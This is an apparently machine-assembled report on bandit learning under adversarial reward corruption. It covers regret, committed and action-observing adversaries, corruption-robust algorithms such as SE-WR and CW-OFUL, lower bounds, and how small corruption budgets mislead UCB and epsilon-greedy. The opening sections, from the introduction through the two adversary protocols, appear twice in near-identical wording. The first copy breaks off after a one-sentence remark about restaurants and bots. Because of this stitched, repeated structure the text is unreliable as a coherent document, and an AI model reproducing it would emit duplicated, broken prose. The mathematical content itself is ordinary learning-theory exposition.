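# Unknown corruption budgets in bandit learning: what they cost, and the tradeoff between robustness and clean-case regret

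## What is a corruption budget, and when is it unknown?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Bandit models are usually applied to advertising, recommendation, pricing and clinical trials. Most of the theory assumes that the learner sees the reward the arm really gave. Research on corruption instead lets an adversary falsify some of the observations, up to a total amount C, called the corruption budget. A learner that knows C can prepare for the worst case. Often the learner does not know C, and the question is how much reward it loses as a result.

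### The stochastic bandit and its regret

The basic version, the stochastic bandit, has K arms and T rounds. Each arm a has a reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean μ(a) unknown to the learner, and each play of the arm draws an independent reward from that distribution. In web advertising, an example from Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the arms are the ads a page could show, and the reward is what the advertiser pays if the visitor clicks.

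Regret measures how much the learner loses by having to find out which arm is best. If a⋆ is the best arm and aₜ the arm played in round t, the regret is

R(T) = T·μ(a⋆) − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ(a⋆) − μ(a), is the average reward lost by playing it once instead of the best arm a⋆, so regret equals the sum over arms of the gap times the number of plays.

Good algorithms achieve two kinds of regret rate on uncorrupted data. The gap-dependent rate is of order (log T)/Δ for each inferior arm. It takes about (log T)/Δ² plays to tell an arm with gap Δ from the best one, because the uncertainty in an average of n rewards shrinks like 1/√n, and each of those plays adds Δ to the regret. The gap-independent rate is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, and holds however small the gaps are. Slivkins derives it from the gap-dependent rate by choosing a cut-off g. Arms with gaps below g add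 at most gT to the regret in total, the others add at most about (K/g) log T, and the best choice of g makes these two bounds equal. No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT) on every instance.

If two ads have click probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, showing the worse one to a million visitors loses 100,000 clicks. The standard algorithm, UCB, plays the arm with the highest average so far plus an uncertainty bonus. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) quotes a bound for UCB of 8·log T/Δ per inferior arm plus a constant, where T is the number of visitors and Δ is the gap in click probability. The logarithmic term is about 1,100 clicks here, while √(KT), with K = 2 arms, is about 1,400. With a hundred million visitors, the logarithmic term rises only to about 1,500 and √(KT) to about 14,000, so the logarithmic rate is far better for a gap this large.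 If the gap is instead 0.0014, which is √(K/T) for a million visitors, the logarithmic bound is useless because it exceeds the roughly 1,400 clicks lost by always showing the worse ad. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, call gaps of this size the prototypical hard case.

Clean regret is the regret an algorithm guarantees when there is no corruption (C = 0). The two rates above are its benchmarks.

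Regret is random because it depends on the rewards and on any random choices the learner makes. A guarantee in expectation bounds its average over all possible runs. A high-probability guarantee fixes a small failure probability δ and bounds the regret in all but a fraction δ of runs. An algorithm that loses 100 clicks in 99% of runs and 500,000 in the rest has an expected regret of about 5,100, although no run has a regret near that figure. Gupta and colleagues turn a high-probability bound into an expected one by setting δ = 1/T. The bad runs then have probability at most 1/T and lose at most T, so they add at most 1 to the average. When regret is computed from realized rewards instead of means, a lucky run can have negative regret. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, prefer high-probability bounds partly because, in an average,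 negative regret from lucky runs can offset very large regret from others.

### Linear bandits

Learning about each article separately is slow when there are ten thousand to choose from. A linear bandit assumes that each arm is a known feature vector a with d coordinates, and that its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩ with a hidden d-dimensional parameter vector θ. Recommending one article then gives information about the others, because the learner estimates the d coordinates of θ instead of a separate mean for each of the K articles.

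The clean rate for K arms becomes √(dT·log K) up to logarithms. For 10,000 articles, 20 features and a million rounds, this is roughly 14,000, compared with 100,000 for √(KT). With many or infinitely many arms, the usual rate is d√T. The ordinary bandit is the special case where every arm has its own coordinate, so d = K and pulling one arm gives no information about the others.

### Corruption, and two ways of counting it

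Lykouris and colleagues introduced the corruption model with click fraud as the leading example. A bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad without clicking on it, so the ad's click rate looks low and the platform shows a competitor's ad instead. Only a small part of the data is false. The rest comes from genuine visitors, who behave like draws from a fixed distribution. Not all corruption is malicious. Their restaurant example includes both fake reviews by competitors and construction work that makes a good restaurant unpleasant for some weeks.

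In each round, the arm has a true reward, but the learner may see a different number. The budget C is an upper bound on the total size of these differences over all T rounds. The definition of this total depends on when the adversary acts, and there are two standard protocols.

A **committed adversary** fixes its changes for every arm before the learner draws one. In each round:

1. The learner chooses a probability distribution over the arms.
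2. Every arm generates a true reward.
3. The adversary, which sees these rewards, the learner's distribution and the whole past, writes down a replacement reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm from its distribution and sees the replacement for that arm.

Each round uses up budget equal to the largest change the adversary makes to any arm, whether or not the learner picks that arm, so the total is C = Σₜ maxₐ |change to a in round t|.

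An **action-observing adversary** waits. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, set out its protocol like this:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. That arm generates a true reward.
3. The adversary sees both the arm and the reward, and chooses a replacement.
4. The learner sees only the replacement.

Here the adversary pays only for changes to arms that the learner actually played: C = Σₜ |change to aₜ in round t|.

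Suppose there are three ads, and in some round the adversary is prepared to shift the first ad's reward by 0.6, the second's by 0.2 and the third's not at all. A committed adversary uses 0.6 of its budget whichever ad the learner shows. An action-observing adversary uses 0.6, 0.2 or nothing, depending on the ad shown. The chosen-arm count therefore never exceeds the largest-change count for the same interference, and it can be much smaller. To lower the first ad's reward by 0.2 every time it appears, an action-observing adversary uses 0.2 per appearance. A committed adversary facing a learner that randomizes cannot tell in advance when the ad will appear, so it must use 0.2 in every round.

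Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the difference in timing is equivalent to the difference in accounting. An adversary that sees the arm before acting is equivalent to one that plans a reward change for every arm in advance, then applies the change for the arm played. Both adversaries can therefore be treated as planning in advance, and they differ only in whether the budget counts the largest planned change or the change applied. This distinction matters only if the learner randomizes. UCB does not, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can compute its next arm and change only that arm's reward, which makes the two counts equal.

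I think the original restaurant and bot examples fall on different sides of this line, even though Lykouris and colleagues modelled both with a committed adversary.

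## What is a corruption budget, and when is it unknown?

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner picks one of a fixed set of actions, called arms, and sees the reward of that arm only. Applications include advertising, recommendation, pricing and clinical trials. Most of the theory assumes that the learner sees the arm's true reward. Research on corruption lets an adversary falsify some of the observations, up to a total amount C, called the corruption budget. A learner that knows C can prepare for the worst that such an adversary could do. Often the learner does not know C, and the question is then how much reward it loses by not knowing.

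### The stochastic bandit and its regret

The basic version, the stochastic bandit, has K arms and T rounds. Each arm a has a reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know, and each play of the arm draws an independent reward from that distribution. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of web advertising, where the arms are the ads a page could show and the reward is what the advertiser pays if the visitor clicks.

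Regret measures how much the learner loses by having to find out which arm is best. If a⋆ is the best arm and aₜ the arm played in round t, the regret is

R(T) = T·μ(a⋆) − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ(a⋆) − μ(a), is the average reward lost by playing it once instead of the best arm, so regret also equals the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its number of plays.

Two rates describe the regret of good algorithms on uncorrupted data. The gap-dependent rate is of order (log T)/Δ for each inferior arm. The uncertainty in an average of n rewards shrinks like 1/√n, so it takes about (log T)/Δ² plays to tell an arm with gap Δ from the best one, and each of those plays adds Δ to the regret. The gap-independent rate is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, and it holds however small the gaps are. Slivkins derives it from the gap-dependent rate by choosing a cut-off g. Arms with gaps below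 g add at most gT to the regret in total, the others add at most about (K/g)·log T, and the best g balances these amounts. No algorithm can do better than order √(KT) on every instance.

Suppose K = 2 ads have click probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, a gap of Δ = 0.1, and are shown to T = 1 million visitors. Showing everyone the worse ad would lose 100,000 clicks. The standard algorithm, UCB, scores each arm by its average so far plus an uncertainty bonus and plays the arm with the top score. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) quotes a regret bound for UCB of 8·log T/Δ per inferior arm, plus a constant, which comes to about 1,100 clicks here, while √(KT) is about 1,400. With a hundred million visitors, the UCB bound rises only to about 1,500 and √(KT) to about 14,000, so the logarithmic rate is far better for a decent gap. But with a million visitors and a gap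 of only √(K/T), or 0.0014, the logarithmic bound is useless because it exceeds the loss from always showing the worse ad, which is about 1,400 clicks. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, call gaps of this size the prototypical hard case.

Clean regret is the regret an algorithm guarantees without corruption (C = 0). The logarithmic and square-root rates are its standard benchmarks.

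Regret is random because it depends on the rewards and any random choices by the learner. A guarantee in expectation bounds its average over runs. A high-probability guarantee fixes a small failure probability δ and bounds the regret in all but a δ share of runs. An algorithm that loses 100 clicks in 99% of runs and 500,000 in the rest has an expected regret of about 5,100, though no run has regret close to that. Gupta and colleagues convert a high-probability bound into an expected one by setting δ = 1/T. The bad runs then lose at most T and have probability 1/T, so they add at most 1 to the average. When regret is computed from realized rewards instead of means, a lucky run can have negative regret. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, prefer high-probability bounds partly because lucky runs can offset very large regret in other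 runs when the results are averaged.

### Linear bandits

Learning about each article separately is slow when there are ten thousand to recommend. A linear bandit represents each article, or arm, as a known d-dimensional feature vector a and assumes that its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩, where θ is an unknown vector shared by all arms. Recommending one article then gives information about the others, because the learner estimates the d coordinates of θ instead of a separate mean for each of the K arms.

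The clean rate for K arms becomes √(dT·log K), again up to logarithms. For 10,000 articles, 20 features and a million rounds, this is roughly 14,000, compared with 100,000 for √(KT). With infinitely many arms, the rate is usually d√T. The ordinary bandit is the special case where each arm has its own coordinate, so d = K and pulling one arm gives no information about the others.

### Corruption, and two ways of counting it

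Lykouris and colleagues introduced the corruption model with click fraud as the leading example. A bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad and then does not click on it, so the ad's click rate looks low and a competitor's ad benefits. Only a small part of the data is false, and the genuine visitors, who are the majority, still behave like draws from a fixed distribution. Not all corruption is malicious. Their restaurant example includes both fake reviews by competitors and construction work that makes a good restaurant unpleasant for a while.

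Each arm has a true reward, but the learner may see a different number. The budget C is an upper bound on the total size of these differences over all T rounds. Which differences count toward the total depends on when the adversary acts.

A committed adversary fixes its changes for every arm before the learner draws one. In each round:

1. The learner chooses a probability distribution over the arms.
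2. Every arm generates a true reward.
3. The adversary, which sees these rewards, the learner's distribution and the whole past, writes down a replacement reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm from its distribution and sees the replacement for that arm.

The corruption budget C bounds Σₜ maxₐ |change to arm a in round t|. Each round contributes the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picked that arm.

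An action-observing adversary waits. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the protocol like this:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. That arm generates a true reward.
3. The adversary sees both the arm and the reward, and chooses a replacement.
4. The learner sees only the replacement.

Here the adversary pays only for changes to arms that the learner actually played: C bounds Σₜ |change to arm aₜ in round t|.

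Suppose there are three ads, and in some round the adversary is prepared to shift the first ad's reward by 0.6, the second's by 0.2 and the third's not at all. A committed adversary uses 0.6 of its budget whichever ad the learner shows. An action-observing adversary uses 0.6, 0.2 or nothing, depending on the ad shown. The chosen-arm count therefore never exceeds the largest-change count for the same interference, and it can be much smaller. For example, to lower the first ad's reward by 0.2 every time it appears, an action-observing adversary uses 0.2 per appearance. A committed adversary can't tell in advance when a randomizing learner will show that ad, so it has to use 0.2 in every round.

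Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, argue that the difference in timing and the difference in accounting are the same difference. An adversary that sees the arm before acting could instead plan a change to each arm's reward in advance, then apply the one for the arm the learner plays. Both adversaries can therefore be described as planning in advance, and they differ only in whether the budget counts the largest planned change or the change that took effect. The distinction matters only if the learner randomizes. UCB does not, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can compute its next arm and change only that arm's reward, which makes the two counts equal.

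The examples in Lykouris and colleagues' paper arguably suit different counts, though their model treats the adversary as committed throughout. Construction noise makes the restaurant less pleasant whether or not the platform recommends it, which fits the committed count. The chosen-arm count suits the bot better, because the bot sees which ad has come up before it withholds its click and need not falsify anything when a search brings up another ad.

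Papers use different names for these adversaries. Liu and colleagues, and Di and Gu (2026) in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, call the committed adversary weak and the action-observing adversary strong. Wang and colleagues call the committed adversary medium, because they reserve "weak" for one that ignores the learner's past choices. They also use "corruption" for what the committed adversary does and "attack" for what the action-observing adversary does. Some authors write C∞ or C′ for the committed adversary's budget. From here on, this report uses "committed" and "action-observing", and C is the budget of whichever adversary is being discussed.

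Other differences in how papers define the corruption budget C matter less. In a linear bandit, the change to an arm's reward can be any function of the arm, so it cannot always be described as a shift in θ. In contextual bandits, where the set of arms or some side information changes from round to round, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) measures the corruption in each round by the largest change over the arms available. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) defines C as the number of corrupted rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a corrupted round changes a reward by at most 1, so a limit on the number of corrupted rounds also limits the sum of the changes.

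### Which rewards count

Regret as defined above uses the true rewards. Lykouris and colleagues instead use the corrupted rewards, on the view that the learner collects what it sees. The two versions differ by at most 2C, because corruption changes the total reward of any fixed arm, and therefore the benchmark, by at most C, and changes the learner's total by at most C. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, note that the right choice depends on whether a fake click counts as a benefit. They add that the choice hardly affects their results, since their upper bounds already contain a term of order C·log T.

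For large C, the choice of regret measure does matter. Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary picks freely, keeps its regret on the corrupted rewards at order √T for any C. Gupta and colleagues point out that it can still have regret proportional to C on the true rewards, because it can offset large losses on honest rounds with gains on falsified ones. They consider true rewards the proper measure for click fraud and fake reviews, where it doesn't matter how well the platform served the bots. From here on, regret means regret on true rewards unless stated otherwise.

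### A total budget and a share of bad data

Robust statistics instead usually limits the fraction ε of observations that may be bad, called the contamination level. In Peter Huber's classical model, each observation comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) applies this model to contextual bandits, with ε below one half. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) uses a stricter rule for ordinary bandits, under which at most a fraction ε of the rewards seen so far from any arm may be false at any time. The adversary can make the false rewards arbitrarily large.

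An ε-fraction limits the share of rewards that can be false, while a budget C limits the total size of the corruption. At ε = 0.05, the stricter rule requires the first 19 rewards from every arm to be genuine, whereas an adversary with C = 19 could falsify all 19 from one arm. Over a million rounds, however, the same ε permits 50,000 false rewards. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, corrupting an ε-fraction of the rounds takes a budget of at most εT, which grows with the horizon T. Accordingly, Gupta and colleagues get a regret term proportional to the contamination rate times T when each round is corrupt with a fixed probability. If the size of rewards is unlimited, an ε-fraction doesn't imply any budget, because a single false reward can exceed any given C.

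### Not knowing C

A learner knows the corruption budget if it has an upper bound on the total corruption, even if it cannot tell which rewards are false. The algorithm takes this bound as an input and adjusts to it, typically by requiring more evidence before it gives up on an arm. Much of the theory, including the recent work of Di and Gu, assumes such an input. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) remark in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* that it is rarely available in practice. In click fraud, for example, the learner does not know how many searches came from bots.

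When C is known, the learner can use a different algorithm for each value of C. If it is unknown, the learner has to choose a single algorithm before the adversary's total corruption is determined. The guarantee is then a formula in C that holds for every value at once, including zero. Lykouris and colleagues call such an algorithm agnostic. The C in the formula is the total corruption the adversary actually introduces, which the learner does not need to know, even at the end.

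In general, the learner cannot measure C from the data and then pick the matching algorithm. If an ad draws clicks from 40% of its apparent visitors, its true rate may be 0.4, or it may be 0.5 with a bot at work, and the observations can look the same. An algorithm responds to the observations, so it behaves identically in both cases and must have tolerable regret in both. Guessing C is also risky. Wei and colleagues observe that an algorithm tuned to a high corruption level incurs extra regret even if the data are clean, while one tuned to a low level may face more corruption than its guarantee covers. An algorithm's robustness threshold is the level of corruption it can withstand before it loses its guarantee, and an unknown C may lie on either side of any threshold the learner picks.

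Not knowing the corruption budget C can, but does not always, increase a learner's regret compared with the best learner that knows C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that if the adversary observes the learner's actions, a learner that doesn't know C cannot, in general, match the known-budget rate for all C.

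## How well can a learner do when it knows the budget?

The benchmark for a learner that doesn't know the corruption budget C is the regret of the best learner that does. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary in this section observes the learner's actions. The benchmark regret is then of order √(KT) + KC for K separate arms and d√T + dC for linear rewards in d dimensions, up to logarithms. In each case, the first term is the regret without corruption and the second is the regret that corruption adds. With few arms or dimensions, the total stays well below T as long as C is a small fraction of T.

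### Elimination with a wider margin

For separate arms, the simplest method is successive elimination. The learner keeps a list of candidate arms, plays each of them once per pass, and drops an arm when its average reward falls too far below the highest average. Wang and colleagues analyse a version called SE-WR, which Lykouris and colleagues had introduced for the committed adversary. After N passes, every remaining average gets the radius

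√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

and the learner drops an arm whose average is more than two radii below the top one.

The square-root term bounds the random error. Except with probability δ, the average of an arm's N genuine rewards is within this distance of its mean, for every arm at all times. The C/N term bounds the effect of the adversary, whose changes total at most C and so can shift the average of an arm's N observed rewards by at most C/N. Each observed average is therefore within one radius, the sum of the two terms, of the arm's true mean. The best arm's average is at most one radius too low, and a rival's is at most one radius too high. Since the rival's true mean is no higher than the best arm's, its average can lead by at most two radii, and the best arm stays on the list. The rule is slightly more cautious than necessary because it allows for the adversary using the whole budget to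 lower one arm's average and then using it again to raise the other's.

An inferior arm with gap Δ is sure to go once the radius has shrunk to Δ/4. Wang and colleagues' proof makes each of the two terms at most Δ/8, for which

N = 64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ

plays are enough. Each play costs Δ, so the arm adds at most 64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C to the regret. Summing over the arms and setting δ = K/T gives regret of order Σ (log T)/Δ + KC. The gap has cancelled out of the corruption term: a smaller gap lets the adversary keep a bad arm in play for longer, but each play of that arm costs less. Lykouris and colleagues' earlier analysis had asked for about (log T + C)/Δ² plays, which makes the corruption cost C/Δ per arm, ten times as much at a gap of 0.1. The improvement comes from treating the two terms separately, because C/N shrinks faster than the noise does.

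This bound becomes useless when gaps are tiny, as in the clean case. To fix this, the learner can stop eliminating arms after a preset number of plays and split the remaining rounds equally among the surviving arms. By then every surviving arm has a gap of at most about √(K·log T/T), so playing them adds at most about √(KT·log T) regret in total, and the overall regret is of order √(KT·log T) + KC whatever the gaps.

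In the earlier example, two ads have click probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 visitors and C = 1,000, enough to falsify the response of one visitor in a thousand. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is √(KT) + KC, or about 1,400 + 2,000 = 3,400 clicks. The corruption term KC is the smaller one when the budget is below √(T/K), or about 700. The rule's actual guarantee has larger constants. With δ = K/T the logarithm is about 28, and the radius reaches Δ/4 = 0.025 after about 111,000 showings of each ad, so the learner loses at most about 11,100 clicks, compared with 100,000 if it always showed the worse ad. With C = 0 the same calculation gives 45,000 showings of each ad and a loss of at most 4,500 clicks.

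### Why a wider margin is not enough for regression

The standard algorithm for linear bandits is OFUL, the linear counterpart of UCB. It estimates θ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large values), surrounds the estimate with a confidence set of plausible parameter vectors, and plays the arm that looks best under the most favourable vector in the set. Wei and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the obvious way to make OFUL robust, enlarging the confidence set by an amount that depends on C, fails however large the set is, even though the learner knows C.

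In their example the true parameter is θ = 1 and there is no noise. For the first n rounds the available arms are −1 and 1. Afterwards they are −s and s, for some small s. In the first n rounds the adversary returns the rewards that θ = −1 would produce, which changes each reward by 2 and uses a budget of 2n. The estimate of θ is now negative. The confidence set is symmetric around the estimate, so widening it raises the optimistic value of both arms equally, and the learner still chooses −s. The later rewards are uncorrupted, but regression weights each of them by the square of the feature, s², and each corrupted reward by 1. The estimate therefore stays negative for about n/s² further rounds, each of which adds 2s to the regret. The adversary maximizes the regret by choosing s = √(n/T), which makes the mistake last for the whole horizon and brings the regret to order √(CT).

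With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the adversary can falsify 500 rounds, and s is about 0.022. The learner loses about 46,000 in total, although it loses less than 0.05 on each wrong choice after round 500.

The example relies on a set of arms that changes over time. When the set is fixed and finite, the learner can play the same arms repeatedly and average their rewards. Robust Phased Elimination, the algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues, does this in epochs of growing length. In each epoch it picks a small set of arms that together measure every direction well, plays each of them at least a minimum number of times, estimates θ from that epoch's averages alone, and drops arms whose estimated reward trails the best by more than a margin that includes C. The minimum is needed because a small amount of corruption could badly distort the average of an arm with few plays. With k arms,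 the regret is of order √(dT·log k) + d^1.5·C.

### Weighting observations by confidence

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, handle changing and even infinite sets of arms by giving some observations less weight in the regression. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, measures how uncertain the learner is about the chosen arm x by

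‖x‖ = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where V = λI + Σ w·xxᵀ.

The sum runs over past rounds, λ is the ridge penalty and I is the identity matrix. The norm is large if x points in a direction that the learner has rarely tried. The new observation then enters the regression with weight

w = min(1, α/‖x‖)

for a threshold α. An observation about a familiar arm counts fully. One about an unfamiliar arm, where a single false reward could move the estimate a long way, counts for less. The learner never has to guess which rewards are false.

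This weight caps the effect of corruption. If the adversary changes the reward in round i by cᵢ, the error in the estimate, measured in the norm that defines the confidence set, is at most Σ |cᵢ|·wᵢ·‖xᵢ‖. The weights keep wᵢ·‖xᵢ‖ at or below α, and later data only make the norm smaller, so the total is at most αC. Without the weights, the only general bound on this error is of order C. Earlier algorithms that widened the confidence set by that much had regret bounds of order d√T + dC√T, which is no better than the trivial bound T when C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000.

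The choice of α balances two costs. The radius of the confidence set is of order √d + αC, where √d comes from noise. Setting α to about √d/C makes the two parts equal, so corruption no longer enlarges the set by more than a constant factor. A small α, however, means that the learner discounts more observations and learns more slowly. The regret in a round is at most twice the radius times ‖x‖, which leaves the sum of the ‖x‖ to bound:

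- In rounds with full weight, the usual analysis of OFUL bounds the sum by about √(dT). Multiplied by a radius of order √d, this gives d√T.
- In rounds with reduced weight, w = α/‖x‖, so ‖x‖ equals w‖x‖²/α. The sum of w‖x‖² over all rounds is only about d up to logarithms, because each weighted play shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction. The sum of the ‖x‖ is therefore about d/α, and multiplying by √d gives dC.

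The regret bound totals d√T + dC, so corruption up to √T does not change its order. If every inferior arm has a gap of at least Δ, He and colleagues also obtain a bound of order d²/Δ + dC.

In Wei and colleagues' example, with λ = 1 and α = 1/C, this weighting reduces the combined weight of the 500 false rewards from 500 to about 0.56. Honest observations outweigh the false ones after roughly 19,000 further rounds, and the total regret is about 1,800 instead of 46,000.

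CW-OFUL has a weaker regret bound than specialised algorithms on a milder problem, in which the true rewards deviate slightly from a linear function in every round. If the deviation is at most 0.01, it counts as corruption with C = 0.01·T, and CW-OFUL's bound gives regret of about 0.01·dT, whereas specialised algorithms achieve 0.01·√d·T. He and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can be optimal for both problems.

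### The cost that no learner avoids

Even a learner that knows C exactly must incur regret of at least order C, written Ω(C). In the simplest argument, which Bogunovic and colleagues take from the work on separate arms, the adversary sets all rewards to zero for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess during those rounds.

The adversary does more damage if it uses its budget only to hide the best arm. In Wang and colleagues' proof, one arm gives a small reward s, all others give nothing, and the adversary replaces the reward with zero whenever the learner plays the good arm. Each replacement uses s of the budget, so the adversary can do this C/s times. To find the good arm, the learner has to play about half of the arms C/s times each. It loses s in reward on each wasted play, so its total loss is about KC/2 whatever the value of s. With 100 arms and C = 1,000, that is about 49,000.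 This gives the Ω(KC) bound, which requires T > KC. A committed adversary cannot hide the arm with so little corruption from a learner that randomizes, and according to Wang and colleagues, its extra damage is of order C, with no factor of K.

For linear rewards, Bogunovic and colleagues prove a lower bound of Ω(dC) using d arms. Each arm has its own coordinate, as in the case of separate arms, so the adversary can hide the best arm as before. Given these results and the clean lower bounds of √(KT) and d√T, SE-WR with its stopping rule and CW-OFUL are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

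### Known-budget results in 2026

More recent work carries these rates over to harder reward models, with algorithms that still take C as an input.

Di and Gu study linear bandits in which one adversary changes θ from round to round and another, which observes the chosen arm, corrupts the rewards. Algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of playing that arm, so that the estimate is correct on average. An adversary that sees the arm can wait for a rare one. If the arm had probability 1/100, each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 100. Liu and colleagues had kept these multipliers small, but their clean term was of order √(d³T). Di and Gu instead limit the influence of each observation through a radius for each arm, and reach √(dT·log K) + dC for K arms and d√T + dC for general sets of arms. Changing rewards therefore do not worsen the rate.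 The general result replaces the set with a grid whose size is exponential in d, and no computationally efficient algorithm is known yet.

A linear model often fits click probabilities poorly, and a logistic one is more natural. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* extends the confidence weights to generalized linear models, which pass a linear score through a curve. The corruption term in its bound is of order dκC, where κ is the inverse of the curve's smallest slope over all allowed arms and parameters. On a logistic curve, the slope at click probability p is p(1 − p), so κ is at least 100 if some ads have a click rate of 1%. The lower bound is of order dC, without κ, so for rarely clicked ads the regret due to corruption could be a hundred times smaller than the guarantee.

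Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, allow heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance, assuming only a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. They limit the influence of extreme rewards with the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors. Their regret is of order d·T^(1/p) + d·T^((2−p)/(2p))·C. At p = 2 this is d√T + dC again. At p = 1.5 and a million rounds, both terms are ten times larger than at p = 2. They ran simulations with 10 dimensions, 5,000 rounds and C equal to 0 or 100. Under heavy-tailed noise, an earlier method that assumes finite variance had nearly linear regret even without corruption, while theirs stayed sublinear.

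Tani and Futami also describe their algorithm as working when C is unknown, but it then needs an upper bound on C, which counts here as knowing the budget. The bound replaces C in the regret, so a bound that is a hundred times too high makes the corruption term a hundred times larger.

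## Why does a small corruption ruin algorithms such as UCB?

UCB's uncertainty bonus covers only random noise, so an adversary with a budget of order log T can make UCB play an inferior arm in almost every round. SE-WR and CW-OFUL withstand corruption because they include the budget C in their margins and weights.

### How UCB loses a good arm

After playing each arm once, UCB ranks the arms by

index = average observed reward + √(2 ln T/N),

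where N counts the plays of that arm so far. For T = 1,000,000 the bonus is about 5.3 after one play, 0.53 after 100 plays and 0.05 after 10,000. An arm's average and bonus change only when UCB plays the arm. Once a good arm's index has dropped below its rival's, UCB collects no more data on the good arm, and nothing corrects the mistake until the rival's index comes down too.

Suppose two arms have means 0.9 and 0.5. On clean data, UCB plays the inferior arm until that arm's index, 0.5 plus the bonus, falls to the better arm's index, which is just over 0.9. This takes about 168 plays, each adding 0.4 to the regret, for a total of about 67.

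If an adversary replaces the better arm's reward with 0 whenever UCB plays it, that arm's index is just its bonus, while the inferior arm's index settles near 0.505. The bonus falls below 0.505 after 27.6/0.505² ≈ 108 plays, so UCB plays the better arm about 110 times and the inferior arm in all the other rounds, for a regret of about 400,000. The better arm's true rewards average 0.9, so replacing them with 0 about 110 times uses just under 100 of the corruption budget. A learner that knew C = 100 could instead run SE-WR, whose regret bound for this pair of arms is about 5,300.

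Regret rises very steeply as the budget approaches that size. If the adversary runs out of budget early, UCB recovers, because each genuine reward of 1 raises the better arm's average by more than the extra play shrinks its bonus. By the same arithmetic, a budget of 50 keeps UCB on the inferior arm for only about 650 plays and causes a regret of about 260. A budget of 90 causes a regret of about 17,000, and one of 98 lasts to the end of the million rounds. UCB's robustness threshold on this problem is therefore a little below 100. About 60 of the 110 falsifications fall in the first thousand rounds, and about 90 in the first ten thousand.

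Many versions of UCB use ln t, the logarithm of the current round, in place of ln T. The bonus of an arm it has stopped playing then grows slowly, so UCB tries that arm again, but rarely. In the example, t grows by about 13% between tries of the better arm, so after a try at round one million, the next comes about 130,000 rounds later. Corrupting each try uses at most 1 unit of the adversary's budget. Keeping the better arm hidden for a billion rounds instead of a million therefore takes only about 50% more budget.

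### Attacks by an adversary that does not know the means

The adversary in the example knows which arm is better. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) removes that assumption. Its adversary observes the chosen arm and tries to make the learner play a particular inferior arm, the target, in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

An adversary that knows the arms' mean rewards can make a target arm look best by lowering every other arm's reward by slightly more than that arm's advantage over the target. An algorithm with logarithmic regret then plays the other arms only about log T times in T rounds, and the adversary corrupts rewards only on those plays. Raising the target's rewards would have the same effect on the learner's ranking of the arms, but the adversary would then have to corrupt rewards in nearly every round.

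An adversary that doesn't know the arms' means has to estimate how much to subtract. Jun and colleagues use the confidence radius β(N), which bounds the error in an average of N genuine rewards. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm, the adversary lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average at least 2β below the target's. This is enough against ε-greedy, which picks a random arm in a few exploration rounds and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. If the exploration probability in round t is proportional to 1/t, the adversary's changes to the rewards total about log T times the sum of the gaps, plus a smaller term for noise.

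An attack on UCB needs a further margin, Δ₀, because UCB's bonus can make it return to a low-scoring arm. In Jun and colleagues' version of UCB, the bonus for an arm played N times is 3σ√(log t/N), where σ measures the noise. UCB returns to a non-target arm only if this bonus exceeds Δ₀, so it plays that arm at most about 9σ²·log T/Δ₀² times. A larger margin reduces the number of these plays but requires more corruption in each. With Δ₀ of order σ, the total corruption is of order log T. In simulations with two arms and ten million rounds, the attacked learner played the target in all but two rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the corruption came at the start, as in the worked example.

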